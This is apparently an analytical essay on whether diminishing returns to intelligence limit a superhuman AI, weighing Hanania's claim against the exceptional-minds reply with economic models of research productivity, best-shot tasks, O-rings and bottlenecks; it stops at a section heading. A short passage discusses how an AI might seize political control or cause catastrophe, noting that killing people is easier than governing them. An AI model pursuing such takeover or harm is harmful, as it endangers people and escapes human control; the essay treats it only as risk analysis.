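# Do diminishing returns to intelligence limit what a superhuman AI could do?

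## The claim, the reply and what is in dispute

An input has diminishing returns when each further unit adds less to the outcome than the one before. On a small field, for example, a twentieth farmhand adds much less to the harvest than a second. Some writers think that intelligence also has diminishing returns, and conclude that an artificial intelligence (AI) cleverer than any human would change the world less than many people hope or fear. A common reply is that one extraordinary person can do what no crowd of ordinary people could. The mathematician John von Neumann is the most often cited example. On this view, an AI might have very large effects even if it surpassed humans in only a few fields.

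### Two statements of the claim

In February 2023 the political commentator Richard Hanania, in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, made diminishing returns his main objection to the idea that AI might destroy humanity. The title refers to the Chinese Communist Party and to a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips ends up turning everything, including people, into paperclips. Hanania called himself a complete novice on AI, described his confidence as "pretty low" and asked readers to tell him where he went wrong.

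According to Hanania, people who fear such a machine picture intelligence as a single line, with a fly at an IQ of 4, an ape at 40, an ordinary person at 100, a genius at 160 and the machine at a thousand or a million, and they assume that power over the world rises all the way along it. He doubts that power keeps rising at the top, for two reasons. Some problems are too easy for extra intelligence to help. Perhaps it takes an IQ of 95 to grasp that 5 × 5 = 25, and a higher IQ adds nothing. Other problems are too hard. Someone with an IQ of 120 will give a more sensible answer than someone with 80 to the question of how the United States could bring democracy to China, but Hanania is not sure that 160 improves on 120. For the most extreme goals, such as persuading Xi Jinping to resign, move to America and take up professional football, he puts the chance of success at zero for any intelligence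 "on the scales we're used to". He thinks people miss this because they focus on the narrow band of things that some humans can do and others can't, such as finishing college or making a discovery in physics, when most problems lie outside that band.

The argument holds for easy problems, because once everyone can solve a problem, extra intelligence has nothing left to add. It is weaker for hard problems. On the assumptions of his own multiplication example, neither an ape nor a person with an IQ of 70 understands 5 × 5, so an observer who had seen only those two would conclude that intelligence is useless for arithmetic. Similarly, if performance is flat between IQs of 120 and 160, either no amount of intelligence would help or the threshold lies somewhere above 160. Evidence from humans alone can't always show which is true, and a superhuman AI is by definition outside the human range.

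Three years later the economics writer Noah Smith reached the same idea, starting instead from what AI had already done. In a 2026 essay for his newsletter, Noahpinion, he lists recent results: an AI model had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for 87 years, and another had settled an important question in quantum cryptography. Yet people still drive to work, sit in front of a computer and collect a paycheck, he writes. Employment hasn't been greatly disrupted, and productivity growth is decent but not amazing. Smith asks why so little has changed.

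Smith collects several different answers. The writer Ruxandra Teslo blames bottlenecks, which are necessary steps that limit the whole process however much everything else improves. The ones she has in mind are governance and other frictions. François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring what AI systems can do, thinks intelligence itself has an upper bound. He compares raising it to making a ball rounder, which changes little once the ball is nearly a sphere. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point to irreducible error, the part of a prediction error that no reasoner could remove with the data available. They think trained humans are already close to that limit in many fields. Smith treats a limit of this kind only as a possibility, and he expects large productivity gains from AI anyway, mostly for reasons that don't depend on its being much smarter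 than a person.

His observation doesn't show which of these explanations is right. It could also mean that too little time has passed. By Smith's own account, the Jacobian result was only days old when he wrote, and a theorem shouldn't be expected to affect employment figures that soon.

### Von Neumann and the reply

John von Neumann (1903–1957) was a Hungarian-born American mathematician who worked on the foundations of quantum mechanics, co-founded game theory, helped to design the first atomic bombs and described the layout that most computers still follow. He is the standard example partly because of that range and partly because he impressed other eminent scientists. The physicist Hans Bethe, himself a Nobel laureate, wondered whether a brain like von Neumann's pointed to a species superior to man. In a well-known anecdote, which appears in Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*,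 von Neumann was given a puzzle that can be solved slowly by summing an infinite series or quickly with a trick. He supposedly answered at once, and when the questioner remarked that he must know the trick, he said that he had summed the series. According to Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that von Neumann had spoken of a technological "singularity". People in online discussions now use him as a benchmark for intelligence. One scale of AI progress, in the forum thread *The first super-intelligent AGI will be built by a team*, runs from "dumb human" through a smart graduate student to von Neumann, "smartest human ever", with the superhuman levels above him. All of this is evidence of how clever he was, which is a separate question from how much he changed the course of events.

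Hanania published an early form of the reply, which didn't mention von Neumann, in a follow-up post. It was a comment by a reader called Julius, who accepted diminishing returns but thought they would set in "domain by domain". Julius wrote that even a being with an IQ of 1,000 could probably not solve the three-body problem (predicting how three bodies move under each other's gravity), but that it would have tremendous value running a hedge fund.

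### The two arguments, premise by premise

The claim, with its steps made explicit:

1. Intelligence beyond the human level adds ever less to what one can achieve.
2. An AI's advantage over humans is added intelligence.
3. So the effects of a superhuman AI are limited.

Hanania states the claim in *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*: returns to intelligence diminish massively, so a super AI "is not going to have that much of an advantage".

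The exceptional-minds reply:

1. In some domains one exceptional mind achieves what no number of average minds can.
2. An AI could be exceptional in such domains.
3. Some of these domains matter greatly to the world.
4. So the effects of such an AI could be large, even if returns to intelligence diminish on average.

The first premises of the two arguments don't contradict each other, because one is about problems in general and the other is about a selection of them. Hanania writes that returns diminish for "most problems in the universe", a count that doesn't weigh problems by importance. It includes problems like 5 × 5, which nobody needs help with, and getting Xi Jinping to play for the Kansas City Chiefs, which hardly anyone wants. If returns were flat on 95 problems in a hundred and steep on the other five, his sentence would be true, but the size of the AI's effect would depend entirely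 on which five they were. The claim's conclusion follows only if its first premise holds in every domain that matters, which is much harder to show.

In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Tyler Cowen defended a version of each first premise within a few minutes. He argued that when an economy gets a lot more intelligence, its other constraints bind harder and the marginal value of further intelligence falls. Patel then asked about a model in which population drives growth. Cowen rejected it, saying that progress depends on "the quality of your best people or institutions". Patel objected that the two answers conflict, and Cowen replied that even the best people are "frustrated by all kinds of things". The answers are compatible, because exceptional people can matter more than numbers while something else limits even them. But the two sides disagree about how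 much room the limits leave, and Cowen gave no estimate of it in his reply.

The second premise of the claim is also questionable. Software can be fast and its owners can copy it, but neither advantage is added intelligence in the sense used in the first premise.

### Diminishing returns and saturation

The word "limited" in the claim's conclusion could describe either of two patterns. Under plain diminishing returns, each unit of input adds less than the last, but the total may still grow without end. Under saturation, the stronger case, the total approaches a fixed ceiling however much input one adds. If x is the amount of input, a total of log x (the natural logarithm) follows the first pattern, and a total of 1 − 1/x follows the second, with a ceiling of 1.

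| x | log x | 1 − 1/x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 0.9999 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 0.999999 |

Returns diminish in both columns. Going from 1 to 2 adds 0.69 in the first and 0.5 in the second, while going from 100 to 101 adds only about 0.01 and 0.0001. But the logarithm in the first column grows without limit, and the values in the second never reach 1.

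Suppose the best human is at x = 100 and an AI is at x = 10,000. In the logarithmic world the AI achieves twice as much as the best human. In the saturating world it achieves about 1 percent more, and no later AI can do much better. The claim therefore follows easily from saturation, but it follows from diminishing returns alone only if the extra input is also scarce or expensive, since doubling achievement in the logarithmic world took a hundred times the input. A commenter in the forum thread *Intelligence has no upper limit, instead of diminishing sharply in relative utility* points out that returns can diminish for a long time and still be worth pursuing. The essayist Gwern writes in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that arguments from diminishing returns to computing leave out "nonlinear returns to small intelligence advantages". In a contest, for example, a slightly better player may win nearly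 every game.

Chollet's analogy of an ever-rounder ball clearly describes saturation. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe saturation when they expect human forecasters to be near the limit already. Hanania's "massive diminishing returns" may or may not mean saturation.

A more basic difficulty is that x has no agreed unit. IQ won't work because it ranks people against one another. Fifteen points are one standard deviation of the population, so an IQ of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above the average, where there is nobody to compare it with. Hanania concedes that the scale means nothing at that height. How a curve bends depends on the scale used for the input. If the input is measured by its logarithm, the first curve in the table becomes a straight line, with constant returns. So no one can say whether returns to intelligence diminish without first specifying the input, such as computing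 power, hours of thought or the number of researchers. Saturation depends less on this choice, because stretching or squeezing the horizontal axis does not move a ceiling.

A related dispute, often described in the same terms, is about how hard it is to produce more intelligence. The forum post *Why do People Think Intelligence Will be “Easy”?* predicts sharply diminishing returns to investment in cognition just beyond the human level. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that the idea of AI rapidly improving itself to vastly superhuman levels rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth. The claim at issue here is about what intelligence achieves once it exists, so someone can consistently accept it and reject these two arguments, or the reverse.

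### Narrow and general ability

General superhuman ability means surpassing humans across "virtually all domains", a phrase the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a think tank, used to describe Silicon Valley's idea of superintelligence. Narrow superhuman ability means outperforming the best humans in some domains but not all. A chess program has it, and so do the systems in Smith's essay, though he calls them superintelligent (a reader of Noahpinion complained that his use of the word confuses the issue). Smith accepts that humans still do better at some mental tasks, but he expects those last advantages to vanish quickly.

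The reply requires only narrow ability, which is a much weaker condition than the scenarios Hanania had in mind require. But von Neumann is an awkward example for it, since he was famous for being good at so many things. Cowen raised a related worry in *Richard Hanania on AGI risk* (2023), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution that largely endorsed Hanania's argument. He observed that the basketball player LeBron James was hardly ever the best in the league at any single skill, and excelled by combining them. Cowen likened artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he did not expect to arrive, to a player who leads the league in free throws or rebounds. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Hanania quotes at length, starts instead with a person known for exceptional ability. In many areas, he says, "Einstein was no Einstein", and Einstein's politics included an impracticable plan for world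 government.

If great achievement usually comes from a combination of abilities, an AI that is exceptional at only one may achieve less than expected. But the basketball comparison depends on the lead in that ability being modest. The league's best free-throw shooter is only a little better than the second best, and a player who never missed from anywhere on the court would be far more valuable than either.

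### Large effects and catastrophic ones

An effect can be very large without being a catastrophe, which for Hanania meant AI killing most people or permanently taking control away from them. Cowen believes in diminishing returns, but he told Patel that he expects AI to add about half a percentage point a year to economic growth. After 35 years, an economy that would otherwise have grown by 2 percent a year would be about 19 percent larger than it would have been without that boost. He also expects drugs that now take twenty years to arrive in ten, and he calls the long-run result a transformation of the entire world.

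AI could disappoint economically and still be dangerous. In his first essay, Hanania imagined a machine that had to work its way up through California politics, then Washington, then the world, with each step harder than the last. Readers replied that killing people is easier than governing them and requires no deep model of society. Hanania called these the most important comments he received and admitted that they had refuted one of his objections. Even if returns to intelligence diminish steeply for running a country, that might hardly limit an AI's ability to wreck one.

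The reply also has a gap. Its conclusion is that an AI could have large effects, but a machine that only proved theorems or designed better batteries might satisfy every premise. To get from large effects to catastrophe, one has to add that the AI excels in a domain where great skill is dangerous, that the AI or somebody using it uses that skill to do harm, and that the defences fail.

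## Why more minds and better minds are different things

The best-known evidence for diminishing returns in research comes from economists who count researchers, while the exceptional-minds reply is about how good those researchers are. A thousand extra people might add little to a field while one much better person adds a lot, so a poor return from adding researchers doesn't show that better ones would also add little. How much the two returns differ depends on how people's contributions combine in a given task.

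### Falling research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Research productivity here means growth per researcher. If the number of researchers rises tenfold while the growth rate stays the same, research productivity falls to a tenth of what it was. Bloom and his co-authors made this calculation for a range of industries, products and firms, and found in each case that research effort rose substantially while research productivity fell sharply.

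Their most famous case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Chipmakers kept up that pace for decades, but by the end they needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate therefore fell to less than an eighteenth of what it had been, a decline of roughly 7 percent a year over about forty years.

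For the United States as a whole, Bloom and colleagues estimated the "effective" number of researchers by dividing spending on intellectual property products by the wage of men with at least a bachelor's degree, as Ekerdt and Wu (2024) explain in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*. That number has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while the growth of total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) was flat or declining. So research productivity in the whole economy must have fallen by a factor of at least 23.

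Dividing research spending by the average wage adjusts the count of researchers for quality indirectly, because someone paid three times the average wage counts as three researchers. That adjustment is reasonable if pay is proportional to what people discover. But if that person discovers a hundred times as much as a colleague on the average wage, they still count as only three.

### Why the fall doesn't measure the return to ability

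Bloom and colleagues track total research effort over time. Measuring the return to ability would instead require comparing better and worse researchers working on similar problems at the same time.

The usual equation for the production of ideas also assumes an answer to the question. In the version that Ekerdt and Wu use,

new ideas per year = A^φ × Z

where A is the stock of existing ideas, Z is the total amount of research labour and φ (phi) is a number below 1. If φ is positive, old ideas help people to find new ones. If it is negative, earlier researchers have taken the easy ideas and each new one is harder to find. In both cases the growth rate falls as the stock grows, unless Z keeps rising. This is what "diminishing returns" means in most of this literature. It concerns the stock of ideas, and at any given moment doubling Z still doubles the flow of new ones.

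Z is the number of researchers multiplied by their average ability, so one researcher with ten units of ability counts the same as ten researchers with one unit each. The reply is that this equivalence does not hold everywhere, and nobody can test that claim by fitting data to an equation with the equivalence built in.

Ekerdt and Wu use the equation to show that the quality of researchers has changed along with their number. The share of American workers in research has tripled since the 1960s, and they argue that the newcomers were less able on average than existing researchers. Part of their evidence is that people who left research for other graduate jobs earned less than researchers who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of the profession were less able than its average member. They also cite Danish data in which the average IQ of new doctoral students dropped substantially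 when the number of places grew after 2002. In their model, the average ability of American researchers fell by about 49 percent between 1960 and 2017, mainly because many more people went to college.

If that is right, some of the fall in research productivity will stop once the share of workers in research stops rising. With this included, Ekerdt and Wu predict long-run growth 1.85 times as fast as the same models otherwise imply. The 49 percent figure depends on inferring ability from earnings and on an assumed distribution of ability. It comes from a November 2024 draft, and Ekerdt and Wu were still updating the paper's appendix in July 2026. The figure also leaves most of the decline in research productivity unexplained. If the average ability of chip researchers had halved, that would explain a factor of two in the eighteenfold decline, and the remaining factor of nine would need another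 cause.

### Sums, best shots and weakest links

In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983) studied public goods, such as flood defences, which benefit everyone regardless of who pays for them. Economists had usually assumed that the amount provided was the sum of what each person contributed. Hirshleifer pointed out that it might instead be the smallest contribution or the largest.

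The same rules can describe mental work if a person's contribution increases with ability:

- In an additive task, the contributions add up. Digging a ditch is an example, since its length depends on the total amount of earth that the diggers move.
- In a best-shot task, only the best contribution counts. A mathematical conjecture needs one correct proof, and a thousand failed attempts don't detract from it.
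- In a weakest-link task, the worst contribution sets the result. A chain breaks at its weakest link however strong the others are.

Suppose that five people have scores of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8. The table compares three ways of improving the group.

| Group | Additive (sum) | Best-shot (maximum) | Weakest-link (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original five | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| Ten more people scoring 3 each | 50 | 8 | 2 |
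| The top score doubles to 16 | 28 | 16 | 2 |
| The lowest score rises to 3 | 21 | 8 | 3 |

Adding ordinary people is by far the best policy for digging the ditch, but it doesn't help with the proof, which depends on the best person's ability. Doubling that person's ability doubles the result on the proof, but adds less to the total digging than three ordinary people would. Neither policy strengthens the chain, because its strength depends on the weakest link.

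The number of workers matters for the ditch and exceptional talent hardly does, while the opposite is true for the proof. Most real projects lie somewhere between the two. Cornes and Hartley (2006) analysed a more general formula for combining contributions, and formulas of that family appear again in the next section, on bottlenecks.

### Superstars and O-rings

Two well-known economic models explain why quality can matter more than quantity, and they do so for different reasons.

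The economist Sherwin Rosen published *The Economics of Superstars* in 1981 to explain why a few performers in some professions earn enormous sums. He argued that quantity is a poor substitute for quality, so an evening with several mediocre singers isn't worth an evening with one great one. He also argued that a performer can serve a much larger audience at little extra cost, for example by making a recording. Together, these conditions let the best performers take most of the market, so a small difference in talent can produce a huge difference in income.

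Proofs and inventions have both features. Ten weak proofs don't make a good one, and once someone finds a good one, everyone can use it. But Rosen was explaining what people earn, which may differ greatly from what they contribute. If the best singer is 1 percent better than the second best and sells ten times as many records, the public would lose only about 1 percent in quality if she retired. An exceptional mind supports the reply only if it is far ahead of the next best, or can do something the next best can't do at all.

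Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built on Rosen's work but was interested in mistakes. The name refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one of them, a seal called an O-ring, malfunction. In Kremer's model a product requires n tasks, and a worker's skill q is the share of the product's full value that survives, on average, after that worker has done one of them. A worker with a q of 0.95 might do the job perfectly 95 percent of the time and ruin the product the other 5 percent. Leaving capital aside, expected output is

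q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × n × B

where B is output per worker when nobody makes a mistake.

With ten tasks, the product keeps about 60 percent of its value on average if q is 0.95 for every task, and about 90 percent if q is 0.99. With a hundred tasks, the 0.99 team produces about 62 times as much as the 0.95 team. Small differences in skill across a whole team therefore produce large differences in output. In this model, returns to the skill of the whole workforce increase, at least until everyone is perfect.

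Kremer assumes that a firm can't make up for workers' low skill by adding more workers to the same chain of production. Two mediocre chefs, for example, don't replace a good one. The firm can hire more people and run a second chain, but then it gets twice as many products with the same flaws.

All this seems to favour the exceptional mind, but only if the rest of the team is also very good. If one of the ten workers with a q of 0.95 became perfect, output would rise by about 5 percent, and no further improvement in that worker could add anything, because q can't exceed 1. This limit is milder than Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule, under which improving one of ten equal workers would achieve nothing, but it still restricts how much an AI that is superhuman at a single step could add.

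The model also leaves out the ability to redesign the product, which matters for the reply. Skill in the model means avoiding mistakes, and the value of a perfect product is fixed. A worker who redesigned the shuttle so that it no longer needed O-rings would have changed n or B, which Kremer's workers can't do.

The economist Garett Jones proposed that every country has some jobs with increasing returns to skill, as in Kremer's model, and a "foolproof" sector of jobs without them. Collins's *O-ring and foolproof sectors* gives cleaning and gardening as examples of foolproof jobs. In those jobs a less skilled worker is slower but doesn't ruin the product, so a couple of less skilled workers can replace one highly skilled worker. Jones used the distinction to explain why differences in measured skill seem to matter little for the incomes of individuals within a country but a great deal for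 the incomes of whole countries. If he is right, someone who looked only at individual wages would underestimate what skill can do.

### How good is the best person in a crowd?

The difference between additive and best-shot tasks is much larger for large crowds. Suppose the ability a task requires follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and the crowd is a random sample of people. The table gives the expected ability of the best person in the crowd, with the equivalent IQ in the last column.

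| People in the crowd | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | On an IQ scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 149 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 158 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 173 |
| 10,000,000,000 | 6.45 | 197 |

The last row comes from Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, which compares several methods of computing such values. There is no exact general formula, but *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* offers a short one that works for crowds of up to a hundred million:

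expected best ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

The formula agrees with the first three rows of the table to within about 0.01. It takes the logarithm of n twice, which is why the best member improves so slowly as the crowd grows. Going from a thousand people to a million raises the best member by only 1.6 standard deviations.

A random crowd would need nearly 600 million people before we could expect its best member to be 6 standard deviations above the mean. On a best-shot task, one person at that level can therefore be expected to do as well as the whole crowd.

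On an additive task, where a group's output is the sum of what each member produces, one exceptional person adds very little. If the average digger moves 10 barrows of earth an hour, with a standard deviation of 2, someone 6 standard deviations above the mean moves 22, as much as 2.2 average diggers. In a crew of a thousand, replacing an average digger with this person raises the hourly total from 10,000 barrows to 10,012, or by 0.12 percent.

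Even on a best-shot task, the value of an exceptional person depends on how hard the problem is. If anyone at least 3 standard deviations above the mean can find a proof, a random crowd of a thousand has about a 74 percent chance of including such a person, and a crowd of ten thousand almost certainly does, so a genius adds little. If the proof requires someone at least 5.5 standard deviations above the mean, a thousand people have about one chance in 50,000 of including one, and even a million have only about a 2 percent chance. The genius can find either proof but is hard to replace only on the second, which is another form of Hanania's point about easy problems.

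The example also shows an ambiguity in the reply's first premise, that one exceptional mind achieves what no number of average minds can. If "average minds" means people exactly at the mean, no number of them reaches 3 standard deviations above it, let alone 6. But real populations vary. A million people chosen at random will probably include someone nearly 5 standard deviations above the mean, and that person is the fair comparison. For real populations, the premise should be that matching an exceptional mind can take more people than anyone could assemble.

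The ability in the table is ability at the task itself, which IQ predicts only imperfectly. Gwern points out that the person who is best at one thing is rarely the best at another, even a closely related one, so the smartest scientist is usually not the most influential. Suppose IQ and skill at finding proofs had a correlation of 0.5. Someone 6 standard deviations above the mean in IQ would then be, on average, only 3 above it in finding proofs, and would be worth a crowd of fewer than 500. So von Neumann's mental arithmetic is weaker evidence than one might think of how many mathematicians he could replace.

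The expected ability of the best researcher rises slowly as a field grows, which suggests another reading of the evidence from Bloom and colleagues. Suppose that progress in a field depended entirely on its best researcher, and that the field grew 18-fold, from 1,000 people to 18,000. The expected ability of the best researcher would rise from 3.24 to about 4.0 standard deviations above the mean, so output per researcher could fall steeply even if ideas were no harder to find. The real increase might be smaller, because the most able people had probably already joined the field. Progress in chipmaking is unlikely to depend only on the best researcher, since it involves many steps that all have to work, so this is probably not the whole explanation there. But data on total researchers and growth can't distinguish this explanation from ideas becoming harder to find.

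If ideas are becoming harder to find, the difficulty of the problems still open would rise from 3 standard deviations towards 5.5. Everyone, including the genius, would solve fewer of them, but the genius's lead over everyone else would grow. Research productivity can therefore fall while the relative advantage of the very best minds rises, a possibility that the claim about diminishing returns tends to leave out.

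### The missing unit of intelligence

One objection is that intelligence has no agreed unit. Test-makers choose the IQ scale so that scores form a bell curve, so "3.24 standard deviations above the mean" mostly means that fewer than one person in a thousand scores higher. On another scale that ranks people in the same order, the best score in a crowd could rise quickly as the crowd grows.

For example, suppose that each extra standard deviation doubles what a person can produce. The expected best of a thousand people, at 3.24, then produces about 9 times as much as someone at the mean, and the expected best of a million, at 4.86, about 29 times as much. The larger crowd's best is now about three times as productive as the smaller crowd's, so the improvement no longer looks slow. The result for additive tasks changes too. A worker 6 standard deviations above the mean produces 64 times as much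 as someone at the mean, and about 50 times the population average (a few very productive people pull the average above the output of someone at the mean). That is much more than 2.2 diggers, but still far less than 600 million.

How we measure results matters as much as how we measure ability. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* on the work of Bloom and colleagues asked why their measure of progress should be the benchmark. They measure progress in percentages, so every doubling of transistor density counts the same. If we instead count the transistors added to a chip, the twentieth doubling, after about forty years, adds more than 500,000 times as many as the first. The number of researchers has grown 18-fold, so each one adds nearly 30,000 times as many transistors as before. Research productivity has therefore either fallen 18-fold or risen nearly 30,000-fold, depending on the measure. Bloom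 and colleagues' choice of percentages is sensible for studying economic growth, which economists also measure in percentages.

The objection defeats any general claim that returns to intelligence diminish, and equally any general claim that they increase. It is weaker against comparisons between people and crowds. To find how many randomly chosen people would match a given person on a task, we only need to know which result is better or, for additive tasks, how much each person produced, so we don't need a scale of intelligence. Kremer avoids the problem in a similar way, by defining skill by what happens to the product.

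This solution becomes less reliable beyond the human range. The figure of 600 million assumes that the bell curve keeps its shape far out in the tail, where there are very few people to check it against. For an ability of 7 standard deviations, the same calculation gives about 450 billion people, more than fifty times the world's population. A result that large shows only that no available number of people would be enough, which is easier to establish by looking at whether people have failed at the task.

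### Can a crowd split the problem?

A more practical objection is that many best-shot problems can be divided among ordinary workers. Finding a lost ring on a beach is a best-shot task by Hirshleifer's rule, since only one person needs to find it. But a thousand ordinary people will find it sooner than one person with superb eyesight, because they can each search a different strip of sand.

Whether a crowd can solve a problem depends on the chance that an ordinary attempt succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then n attempts produce at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one success is about 63 percent after a thousand attempts and over 99 percent after five thousand. If p is one in a trillion, everyone in the world could try once and the chance would still be less than 1 percent. In practice it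 could be even lower, since people with the same training tend to try the same things and fail in the same way.

So to support the reply, a best-shot task must also be one where ordinary attempts are almost certain to fail, and where breaking the problem up doesn't improve their chances. Solving an easy problem alone, or completing a search that a larger team could have finished, isn't evidence for the reply.

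Splitting a problem also changes what solving it requires. A long proof might break down into fifty lemmas, smaller results that together establish the main one, and fifty competent mathematicians could take one each. But an error in any essential lemma spoils the proof. If each mathematician is right 95 percent of the time, all fifty are right only about 8 percent of the time, unless somebody checks the work. The group can prove the lemmas without a genius, but it has to be reliable, as in Kremer's model.

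Somebody also has to find the right fifty lemmas. Kremer, making a different point, gives a good example of how such work can be divided. One of Rembrandt's assistants would prepare the canvas, another would paint most of a figure, and Rembrandt would then paint the face and hands. The assistants saved him a lot of time, so the objection is right that ordinary workers can do much of what a master does. But a larger workshop would have produced more prepared canvases without improving the faces.

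Problems that need an exceptional mind today may need only competent people later, usually because somebody has found a general method in the meantime. Until Newton and Leibniz developed calculus in the late seventeenth century, finding the area under an awkward curve took someone with the ability of Archimedes. A student can now do it with rules from a textbook. A large enough group of ordinary workers can therefore compete seriously with a genius on problems with a known method, but much less well on problems where the method has yet to be found.

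## How bottlenecks limit the gain from intelligence

Most projects need more than the right method. Somebody may still have to build the equipment, run the experiment and obtain a permit, and greater intelligence doesn't necessarily make any of that faster. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and used to work in biology, compares this to an air force that has run out of planes, where hiring more pilots doesn't help much.

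In economics, the marginal return to an input is the extra output from one more unit of it when the other inputs stay fixed. Amodei proposed talking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, and asking of each task "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?"

He lists five things that could limit the gain from intelligence. Processes in the outside world take time, such as the days cells need to grow or the years a human trial can take. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where there are too few accelerator results to choose between the many theories. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict, which is the subject of the next section. People impose constraints through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials. Physical laws set limits that nobody can break, such as the speed of light.

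Amodei finds it equally implausible that a superhuman AI would add little and that it would transform the world within days. He expects something in between that varies from field to field. His list doesn't show how much the limits matter. They might reduce a thousandfold gain to a hundredfold one, or to almost nothing.

### Averaging over research tasks

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, takes up Amodei's question and tries to put numbers on it. (He is an economist at Northwestern University, and a different person from the Garett Jones of the foolproof sector.) He treats research as a large set of tasks, such as choosing a question, running an experiment and analysing the results. People can do all of them. Machines do some of them, and "machines" here includes microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. Progress then follows the formula

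rate of progress = c × A^φ × (average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

where c is a constant, A is the level that research has already reached (of life expectancy, say, or the efficiency of solar cells) and r is the output of each task. The number φ has the same role as in Ekerdt and Wu's equation.

The new element, the bottleneck parameter θ (theta), determines what kind of average the formula takes. Suppose a project has two equally important tasks, and the output of one stays at 1 while the output of the other rises.

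| Output of the improving task | Arithmetic mean (θ = 1) | Geometric mean (θ = 0) | Harmonic mean (θ = −1) | Minimum (θ = −∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.16 | 1.82 | 1 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 10 | 1.98 | 1 |
| Without limit | No limit | No limit | 2 | 1 |

The arithmetic mean corresponds to an additive task and the minimum to a weakest-link task. With the geometric mean, returns diminish but the total keeps growing. With the harmonic mean, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of their reciprocals, the total levels off at 2. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) used the harmonic mean to sum up his view that "bottlenecks kill infinities."

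He assumes throughout that θ is below zero, so his model builds in saturation for any task that doesn't improve. That assumption is reasonable for a product like Kremer's space shuttle, but it doesn't cover how people combine their efforts *within* a task. For example, finding a proof can be a best-shot task for the mathematicians who attempt it and also one of several steps in a larger project that all have to go well.

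### What infinitely productive machines would add

Jones's main example uses θ = −1 and assumes that machines account for a third of research spending, because labour accounts for about two-thirds in American and international statistics. In this example, if machines became infinitely productive at everything they already do, the rate of progress would rise by a factor of only 2.25.

The harmonic mean behaves like a project whose steps follow one another, so the result can be checked with a project that takes twelve months. Machine tasks take a third of the money and, if the laboratory has divided its budget in the best way, a third of the time, which is four months. Human tasks take the other eight. Infinitely productive machines finish their part instantly and at no cost, which cuts the project to eight months. The laboratory can then spend the savings on hiring 50% more people. If the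 larger staff works 1.5 times as fast, the eight months fall to five and a third, and the whole project is 2.25 times as fast as it was originally.

Even this estimate overstates AI's effect, because many research machines are not computers. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, making it infinitely productive saves two months instead of four. The remaining ten months shrink to eight and a third once the laboratory redistributes the savings, and the rate of progress rises by a factor of 1.44.

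Most of the gain requires far less than infinite productivity. In the more favourable case, machines ten times as productive raise the rate of progress by a factor of 1.68, and machines a hundred times as productive raise it by a factor of 2.04. All further increases in productivity together add about another tenth.

The ceiling rises only when machines take over tasks that people do now. If infinitely productive machines take over a quarter of the human tasks, six months of human work remain. That work used to receive half the budget and now receives all of it, so it takes three months. Progress is then four times as fast as before. If machines take over 90 percent of the human tasks, progress is 225 times as fast. The table gives the ceiling for several shares and three values of θ, calculated from Jones's formula.

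| Share of human tasks that machines take over | θ = −½ | θ = −1 | θ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 2.25 | 1.8 |
| 25% | 8 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 27 | 9 | 5.2 |
| 75% | 216 | 36 | 14.7 |
| 90% | 3,375 | 225 | 58 |

Jones calls AI "transformative" if it makes progress ten times as fast. With θ = −1, that is impossible until machines have taken over 53 percent of the human tasks, no matter how intelligent they are. Beyond that point, the productivity they need falls quickly as they take over more tasks. If machines take over 60 percent, they need to be about a hundred times as productive as today's machines to reach the tenfold gain. At 80 percent, they need to be only about ten times as productive.

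Jones also calculates the effect of machines taking over every human task without getting any better than they are now. In his example, where machines start with half of all tasks, the rate of progress again rises by a factor of 2.25. So machines no better than today's that could do every task would speed up progress as much as infinitely good ones confined to their present tasks. At least in fields that resemble the model, this weakens the exceptional-minds reply, which relies on an AI that is extraordinary at a few things.

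But even if bottlenecks allow only a small increase in the rate of progress, the effect can be very large over time. Jones points out that if productivity growth rose from 1.8 percent a year to 2.6 percent, almost exactly the factor of 1.44, the standard of living after 150 years would be about 50 times today's, compared with about 15 times without the increase. That difference is hard to reconcile with Hanania's conclusion that a superhuman AI won't have much of an advantage.

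But all of these multiples describe only the initial jump. If φ is below 1, as Jones thinks it is for the whole economy, the growth rate falls again as the remaining problems get harder. Keeping it at 2.6 percent for 150 years would require further improvements in AI or ever more research. The 50-fold figure therefore illustrates the effect of a small acceleration and is not a forecast.

### How strong are the bottlenecks?

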